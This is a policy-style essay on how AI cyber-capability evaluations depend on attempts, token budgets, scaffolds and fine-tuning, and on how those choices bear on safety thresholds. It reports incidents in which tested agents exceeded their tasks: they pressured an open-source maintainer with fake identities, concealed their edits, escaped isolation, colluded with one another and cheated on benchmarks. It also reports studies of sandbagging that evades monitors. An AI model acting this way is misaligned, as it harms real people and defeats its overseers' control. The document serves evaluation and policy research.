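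The 100% score therefore means that Astra succeeded at least once in five attempts on every flaw. It leaves open how often a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance, Astra would still get a perfect score about two times in three:

(1 − 0.4⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 0.66.

This scoring suits an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software, but it overstates the chance of success for one who gets a single attempt.

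OpenAI also thinks that prior exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled another published flaw in the same software and used that to get in. A score can be a lower bound on what the model could do with these 41 flaws and still overestimate what it can do with new ones, so a warning about under-elicitation alone is incomplete.

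The SRE-Bench results show why it helps to report scores for different numbers of attempts. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised Astra's score from 88.0% to 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 55.9% to 68.7%. This removed about 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, its four-attempt score would have been 96%. Sol evidently kept failing the same tasks, which can't be inferred from its single-attempt score.

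For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the success rate against output tokens, with a cap on tokens but no time limit. This is the closest the card comes to AISI's method. People who cite such a curve often reduce it to a single number, as in noze's list, which gives only 42.4%.

OpenAI's curve also isn't directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The difference can be very large, since an agent rereads much of its record at every turn. For example, a hypothetical agent that writes 1,000 tokens in each of 100 turns, and rereads everything it has written so far each time, writes 100,000 tokens in total but reads about 5 million. Its budget would be about 50 times as large on AISI's scale as on OpenAI's.

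### Experts who were not allowed to help

In OpenAI's "expert-led" tests on a hardened browser and operating system, the experts only supervised for safety and checked the results, and could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold at a very high reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that each take on part of the work).

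Astra first broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Astra broke the operating system in less than 12 hours.

The ban on help follows from OpenAI's definition of its Critical level, which requires a model to find and exploit new flaws "without human intervention", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. The tests are good evidence of what Astra can do alone, but they don't show the most that could be achieved with it by a skilled attacker, who could steer it away from dead ends. OpenAI points out that most AI-assisted research into software flaws involves this kind of guidance. Although the test configuration was generous, an attacker who knows the target could probably do better.

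### Further training and deliberate underperformance

The card's cyber section contains no results from a version of Astra with added fine-tuning. According to noze, OpenAI measured the highest cyber scores without its production safeguards. Testing without safeguards removes obstacles for the tester but doesn't show what more training would add.

OpenAI has tested models with added cyber training as separate products. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and rated it High but not Critical, the same as the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Each rating level covers a wide range of ability, so the specialised model could be considerably better at hacking and still get the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more capable successor in November, with its own system card. OpenAI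 chose what to train these models for, and an attacker may want something different.

A model might also score low because it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but the warning about lower bounds omits this possibility.

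### Ranges that OpenAI already publishes

Other parts of the Astra card report results across a range of attacker effort, which the cyber section mostly does not do. To test safeguards, OpenAI lets an automated attacker try repeatedly to get harmful help from the model, then plots how often the model resists all n attempts as n increases. Readers can therefore see how protection weakens against a more persistent attacker.

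OpenAI reports a low and a high score for biology tests to allow for refusals. On one test of laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63.33% of the answers right, or 90.00% if refusals count as right. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as an indicative threshold, so Astra passes only on the higher score, which OpenAI used when judging the risk. For some harder biology tests, OpenAI also reports results from the ordinary model and a helpful-only version.

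The company could do the same for hacking, with a score from a standard set-up and another from the strongest set-up it tried.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, draws a different distinction, between the evaluations that informed the decision about the Critical level and additional assessments included for information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the outcome that both new models meet the Critical threshold. The distinction helps readers see which results mattered to the decision, and therefore where under-elicitation would have had the greatest effect.

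### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI

Anthropic mainly compares models in the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It reports that both models match or exceed the older Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 does much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These comparisons show which model is stronger, but not how much a different configuration could raise either model's score.

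Anthropic's product names do distinguish between safeguard configurations, which is important for interpreting scores. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Scores for both would show how much the safeguards reduce what a user can do. Scores for Mythos are more useful for estimating what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

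Google DeepMind publishes its full results in separate safety reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which includes cybersecurity among its four main areas of risk. It summarises the results in model cards, sometimes very briefly. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms and policies, the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that the model has reached Google's "alert threshold" for cyber but not its Critical Capability Level.

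An alert level below the critical one presumably leaves some margin for error. But a reader who sees only that result can't tell how far the model fell short of the critical level, or whether it would have reached it with a larger budget.

AISI gives the most detail about token limits. It now tests leading models at several limits, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. At each limit, it reports how reliably a model succeeds and how hard a task it can manage, so readers can distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

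AISI's reports on individual models are narrower. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its median run took about three times as long and cost $168. These runs all used one configuration, so the spread between them doesn't show how another scaffold or prompt would change the results.

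### Testing until the results level off

Wei and colleagues at Princeton propose that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and the limit on interaction rounds until results stop improving, and show in their report that they did so. Readers could then check that the evaluators hadn't stopped too early.

It is hard to tell when results have stopped improving. On the curve that describes the group's own InterCode results, the ninth attempt adds less than one percentage point. A tester might reasonably stop there, with 80% of tasks solved, although 18 attempts would solve 84% and 100 would solve 92% if the curve continues in the same way. An attacker who makes many attempts can therefore gain a lot even though each one adds little. It would be safer to base the decision to stop on how much the score rises when the number of attempts doubles.

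### Publishing the curve and the set-up

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a function of compute, describe every choice in the test set-up, and compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. Equal budgets matter because newer models benefit more from large budgets.

The researchers' own work shows why evaluators need to describe the test set-up fully. They wanted to know how many tokens evaluators usually allow, but the published tests set their limits in different units, such as output tokens, turns or hours. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they had to estimate the token limit from their own runs by checking how many tokens the models had used when the usual time or turn limit would have ended the test.

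A published curve can also mislead, because it may flatten when a timeout or a cap on turns stops the model from using the extra tokens, even if the model hasn't reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that testing every model in the same way doesn't guarantee that any of them performs as well as it can. They deliberately used simple methods, so their curves are lower bounds on what the models can do.

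### AISI's protocol and minimum informative budgets

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025, covers the earlier step of searching for a good configuration. AISI states on its *Science of Evaluations* page that the protocol is meant to calibrate risk assessments through rigorous elicitation.

In a search like this, the highest score may be due to luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 configurations on 36 tasks, and each configuration has a 50% chance of solving any given task. If the results are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 66%, even though no configuration is better than any other. The tester can avoid this error by choosing the best configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as the Princeton group did with its practice and test tasks.

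AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets". It checks whether giving a model more compute lets it complete harder tasks. If so, the original budget was too small to show the model's limit. A report could then state whether the tester had reached this minimum, which would be more useful than a general warning.

The minimum token budget will differ between models and tasks, and it may be very high. AISI finds that the latest models keep improving at budgets of more than 100 million tokens on its short cyber tasks. It also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on that test and made progress that earlier models could not. Until there is a reliable shortcut, testers can confirm that a budget is large enough only by running the model with a larger one. AISI is therefore working on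 ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

### What nobody has published yet

No public report appears to have tested one of 2026's leading models on the same hacking tasks with different prompts, scaffolds, tools, budgets and further training. In separate published studies, AISI has varied the token budget, Dhakal and colleagues have varied the scaffold and the prompt, and OpenAI has rated model versions with added cyber training.

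We can't add up the gains from these studies, because one change can alter the effect of another. A large token budget is much less useful in a scaffold that can't summarise old records. In the Princeton experiment, heavier training made the agent's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of retrying. Someone would have to test combinations to find out which help an attacker most.

Current reports also don't seem to give separate results for attackers with different budgets, or for targets that allow only one attempt. The models people can modify most freely have had little of this testing. For example, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro without modifying it.

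## What does it cost and risk to measure many configurations?

Testing one model with many prompts, scaffolds, tools and budgets would be expensive, and events in 2026 showed that it can also be dangerous. Evaluators who want to track progress have another reason to keep their configuration unchanged.

### The case for a fixed configuration

AISI tests models with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. This setup understates what the models can do, but it lets AISI calculate time horizons and compare models released years apart.

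Changing the configuration between tests would make the trend hard to interpret. Suppose AISI had tested last year's models with 2.5 million tokens and this year's with 50 million. The larger budget alone raises the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so the larger budget would look like 13 months of progress even if the models were identical.

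Keeping the set-up the same also makes the trend easier to check. If testers worked harder on some models than on others, they couldn't tell whether a jump came from the model or from their own effort. AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A fixed configuration isn't neutral, though, because a low cap understates newer models' ability more, and a standard scaffold may suit some models better than others. Even with a cap, a test doesn't stay useful for long. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks within the 2.5 million limit. Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, so AISI can no longer use success rates there to tell them apart.

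Evaluators can report results for a fixed configuration to show the trend and for a wider range of configurations to show the risk. For token budgets, the same runs can supply both. If an agent solves a task after 20 million tokens, it hadn't solved it by 2.5 million, so evaluators can work out the score at the lower cap without another run. This assumes that the agent didn't know its limit and pace itself to fit. New prompts and scaffolds do require new runs, which make it expensive to test a wide range.

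### How small costs per run add up

AISI paid about $10 on average for a 50-million-token run. It points out that the expense comes from needing many tasks and several repeats of each. A hypothetical tester who tries every combination of three prompts, three scaffolds and three sets of tools has 27 configurations to test. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, that takes 27,000 attempts.

| Plan | Runs | Cost at $10 per run |
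|---|---|---|
| One configuration, full test | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| All 27 configurations, full test | 27,000 | $270,000 |
| All 27 on 20 tasks with two attempts each, then a full test of the best three | 4,080 | $40,800 |

Testers usually need results for a second model too. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, covering the new model and at least one older model for comparison.

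Hard tasks raise the price further. In AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate. If that pattern held, three more doublings would raise the success rate to about 46% and the average price per run to as much as $80.

Time can limit testing more than money does. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish its tests, a deadline that attackers don't face. It can run many agents at once, but that doesn't help a tester who wants to study one run before designing the next. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with 72 hours could finish one such run but not a second, improved one.

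The last plan in the table saves 85% of the cost by screening the configurations first, but 40 runs are too few to rank them reliably. If two configurations both have a 50% chance of solving each task, their scores will differ by at least 10 points more than 40% of the time. A screen of short tasks would also miss scaffolds such as ARTEMIS, which helped GPT-5 on a large network but not on Cybench.

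AISI hopes to avoid some long runs by forecasting their results from cheaper ones, for example by extending the curve of success against tokens. Its own results show that such forecasts could be too low or too high. A forecast based on completed attacks on The Last Ones in 10-million-token runs would have been zero, because every model that finished the range by July 2026 needed a larger budget. Counting steps provides more information, but a forecast based on GLM-5.2's early steps, before it stalled, would have been too high.

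### The AISI incident

AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do without them. In July 2026, agents tested under these conditions acted against real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Agents went beyond the task in 10 of the runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

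In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

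The test's design contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But some agents behaved the same way even with correct instructions. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement.

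Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulated copy of the test and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's understanding of the rules to keep a test contained.

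The incident also damaged the measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Those runs were no longer independent, so pass@k and similar estimates could be wrong.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of runs, and reviewed how it designs tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic confirmed that internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Scores from before and after this change may not be comparable, because newer models may have had fewer tools.

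### Why switching off the internet doesn't settle the matter

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test in which they were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. Agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, shared information with one another and searched outside systems for answers to their tasks. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

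Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI later paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its own security.

The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Some agents also took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort. An evaluator looking for the upper end of a model's range wants much the same conditions, with hard tasks, a large budget and few safeguards.

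Better-behaved models would reduce the danger. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. But these results don't guarantee that Astra would behave the same way in a new scaffold or on a different task. AISI concluded in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

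A simple mistake can also undo the isolation. In one of Irregular's tests, a fictional company happened to share its name with a real internet domain. According to OpenAI's account, the models had been told they were offline, but a configuration error had left them connected. A few agents attacked the real site, taking it for part of the exercise.

Such incidents are rare enough to miss. Irregular estimates that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and most came after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, didn't cover the fourth, which happened in January but was discovered only in August.

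More configurations mean more runs, and more chances for something to go wrong. If one run in 10,000 led to an incident, the 27,000 runs in the full plan above would produce at least one with probability

1 − 0.9999²⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93.

Irregular's environment was faulty, and a well-built one should do better. But even at a tenth of that rate, the probability would be about 24%.

The safest way to test an agent is without internet access, but this also removes tools that real attackers have. The agent can't download a program it turns out to need, read about a newly disclosed flaw or look for a leaked password. For this reason, Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes requires controlled internet access.

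It is unclear how much a sealed test understates a model's ability. Web access rarely helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's worst-case study, but newer agents may make better use of it. Sealing the test also stops agents from looking up published solutions. Scores might therefore fall either because the agent lacks a real attacker's tools or because it can no longer cheat.

Testers can balance isolation and realism by placing approved tools and saved documents inside the sealed network, or by allowing connections to only a few outside services. AISI wants controls fine-grained enough to preserve some realism. However, the agent may need something the testers did not think to include, and any remaining connection must be secure against the agent whose hacking skill they are measuring.

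The most capable models now face some of the tightest limits. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access for its higher-capability models. The upper end of the range also matters most for these models. A report on them should list the tools the agent lacked, so that readers know which attackers the result doesn't represent.

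Containment also adds to the expense. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), recommends limited permissions, login credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that testers have already tried. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A new tool or scaffold can change what an agent has access to, so testers would have to repeat some of these checks for each configuration.

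### What a failed search can show

Even a tester with unlimited money and a perfectly sealed network couldn't prove that a model is unable to do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves the model has an ability, but a failure shows only that the configurations the tester tried didn't work.

Testers can't use statistics to infer the risk of untested configurations from the ones they tested. Repeated failures in one configuration put an upper limit on the agent's likely success rate in that configuration. But failures in 27 configurations don't give a similar limit for a 28th, because the testers didn't choose the 27 at random from everything an attacker might try. For example, the sample couldn't have included a scaffold that somebody invents next year.

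Researchers can still find out which search methods tend to work by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether each method recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully. Reinforcement learning often worked too, even when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers.

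In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover by using a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later AISI study, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Prompting didn't reliably restore the models' full performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration did. However, the same fine-tuning sometimes improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

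These experiments suggest that a range based only on prompts can miss a great deal, and that a failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability. They don't measure how much a hacking test misses. The researchers had hidden the abilities deliberately, mostly in models much weaker than today's, and the tasks were far shorter than an attack on a network. A tester may also have no demonstration to train the model on if few people have the skill. Hacking provides the automatic feedback that reinforcement learning needs, but that feedback is of little use if the model never succeeds during training.

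Results are even less certain when models recognise tests or deliberately underperform. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the behaviour of such models in an evaluation may not reliably predict how they behave elsewhere.

An incomplete search is still useful. Testing 27 configurations gives better grounds for a conclusion than testing a single default set-up, as long as the tester reports the best result as the highest score found and not as the model's limit.

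### Could published results help attackers?

If a study ranks modifications by how much they help, attackers can use the ranking to decide where to spend their money. How useful this is to them depends on what the evaluator publishes. Learning that retries help saves an attacker very little work, but a finished scaffold can save hundreds of hours of skilled work. Attackers already use ready-made scaffolds such as Artex.

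Publishing detailed results for one model carries an intermediate risk. If an evaluator spends $270,000 comparing 27 configurations and publishes the best prompt and code, an attacker can use them without paying for the search. Publishing only the general type of each change and the size of its gain would help attackers much less.

But if evaluators keep the full set-up secret, nobody else can reproduce a result or tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor scaffold. Defenders also need to know which attacks have become cheap. An evaluator could publish the scores, budgets and types of modification, and share the exact prompts and code only with government institutes and other trusted testers. Irregular similarly proposes that organisations share records of its incidents under a framework agreed in advance.

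AI agents read published research too. During the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents found the *ExploitGym* paper and its public code and learned that the benchmark counts a flag only if the agent used the intended flaw. Most had already obtained their flags by cheating but believed this wouldn't be enough, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the extra attacks couldn't have raised their scores.

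## How could a range of results set a safety threshold?

Most leading developers use capability thresholds to decide how to act on test results. These are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. A developer can release a model that falls below the threshold with its ordinary protections, but may have to tighten security, restrict access or stop development if the model is above it. If two configurations give scores on opposite sides of the threshold, whoever chooses the configuration also decides which duties apply.

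### A threshold between 5% and 30%

In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has to add safeguards once a model reaches 20%. If each doubling of the budget adds the same 5.4 percentage points, the model crosses the threshold at about

2 million × 2^(15/5.4) ≈ 14 million tokens.

AISI paid about $10 on average for a 50-million-token run, so a 14-million-token run would cost less than $3. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would save less than a dollar per attempt but would conclude that the model needs no new safeguards.

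The table shows how the decision changes with the rule for choosing the score.

| Rule | Score | New safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test with 2 million tokens | 5% | No |
| Attacker who can spend $1 per attempt | 12% | No |
| Standard test plus a 10-point margin | 15% | No |
| Attacker who can spend $5 per attempt | 25% | Yes |
| Standard test plus a 20-point margin | 25% | Yes |
| Highest result found | 30% | Yes |

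The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, five short runs at a task with a 5% success rate give a 23% chance of at least one success, using only 10 million tokens in total. Chance can also move a score across a 20% threshold. With 10 million tokens, the model's expected score is about 17%, but on a test of 100 tasks it could plausibly score from 10% to 25%. The threshold therefore has no clear meaning until somebody specifies the token budget, the number of attempts and how to treat statistical error.

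### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Safeguards must then cover development as well as release.

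Different parts of a range matter for these definitions. High is about scale, so the most relevant evidence is how cheaply and reliably an attacker could repeat an attack. Critical is mostly about whether the model can do something at all, so the highest result matters more, even if it took many attempts.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also warns that AI could massively boost human attackers before AI automates their work. A realistic attack could include an expert who steers the model, but the Critical definition leaves that case out.

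Under OpenAI's rules on elicitation, tests should approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses and the best scaffolds available, and they should add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound and allows for this uncertainty, but it doesn't specify by how much.

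The configuration is especially important because automated evaluations come first. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance. If a model stays below these thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If it crosses them, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as work by human experts or outside testers. A poor scaffold or a low token limit in the automated evaluations could therefore end the inquiry without a deep dive.

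OpenAI also assumes that if a model did not reach High, versions fine-tuned from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. This is reasonable for a model like gpt-oss, which improved little with further training. But training on CTF runs raised the largest Qwen3 model's score from 22% to 32%, so the assumption may not hold for a model with less agent training.

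### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed further investigation. Its elicitation rules still came close to the idea of a risk envelope. Testers had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to forecast informally whether better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with one that relies more on published risk reports.

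Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, one of its cyber levels required a model to reduce the overall cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. This is a high bar, since free attack software would have cut the average cost by a factor of only about 1.6 in Google DeepMind's study of past attacks. A tenfold reduction would require savings at nearly every stage of an attack.

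The September 2025 version of the framework instead defines the level by expected harm. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds as a safety margin, to give warning before a model reaches the critical level between two rounds of testing. How useful an alert threshold is depends on the test configuration. In the invented example, an alert at 15% would be useless if the tester gave the model only 2 million tokens.

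None of these documents appears to specify how much an attacker can spend, so two evaluators could follow the same framework, choose different budgets and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

A developer can act before it is sure which side of a threshold a model is on. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reversed the usual burden of proof by taking precautions because its evidence no longer showed that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra was above it.

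OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra's workloads were still on hold. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

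OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, after the Hugging Face incident. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. The two sets of precautions overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model classified this way. Two days later, and only 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with safeguards that the company judged sufficient. OpenAI had introduced many of the new protections before the formal classification.

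OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Version 2 of the framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The framework didn't set those standards in advance, so OpenAI could decide during the process what would be enough to continue.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it, and the company doesn't appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier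 AI risk* says that by November the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The choice of configuration and tests also affected the classification. The benchmark results OpenAI published on 1 September came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is intended for defensive security work, not the default product. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". A test of the default product would mostly have measured its safeguards.

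Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer that relied on Irregular's tests alone might have left Astra at High. OpenAI also gave weight to results from its own experts, who had watched the model break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI has not defined how many systems count as "many". The framework allows such judgement, so even a complete range of results wouldn't have settled the classification automatically.

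### What the EU code asks developers to test

The EU's AI Act bases a threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers have extra safety duties if they train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers can't avoid this threshold by testing a model badly, but it also doesn't account for any ability the model gains after training from a new scaffold or a larger token budget.

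The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice was written for about 5 to 15 companies, but the chairs who led its drafting warned that the cut-off may soon cover hundreds of models. They suggested that the European Commission explore thresholds that also consider capabilities. A capability threshold would bring back the problem of choosing a configuration.

The Code already addresses this problem for companies that sign it. Appendix 3.2 requires them to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning the model. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario. They must also match the way people are likely to use the model. This includes scaffolds they know people use with similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own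 model.

That last requirement could matter a great deal for cyber tests, because attackers already run cheap models in ready-made scaffolds such as Artex. A developer that knows this and expects people to use its model in the same way would have trouble justifying a test that gives the model only a basic command line.

The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for its tests before a release. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, but some outside testers seem to get much less time than the Code suggests.

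Developers must then add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. The Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin, but requires it to report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would no longer hold. A range of results can be used to state these conditions directly. In the invented example, the developer could report that the model stays below 20% only if attackers use fewer than 14 million tokens per attempt.

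A single score could also weaken another part of the Code, which lets developers skip independent outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Two models might score alike at a low token limit even if the newer one gains far more from a long run. A developer that knew about this difference couldn't use the exemption if the difference materially increased the risk, but a developer that had tested only at the low limit might never find out.

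### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Laws and guidelines about modified models have also mostly relied on training compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer's duties would have extended to the modified copy. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than one-third of the original's training compute.

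The changes in the Princeton study used far less compute. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the study's 8 GPU-hours amount to at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's one-third level is more than 100,000 times higher. Reaching it would cost about $4 million at the price the Princeton group used, instead of $36. Prompts, scaffolds and retries use no training compute, so they would never count as modifications under this rule, however much they improved an attack.

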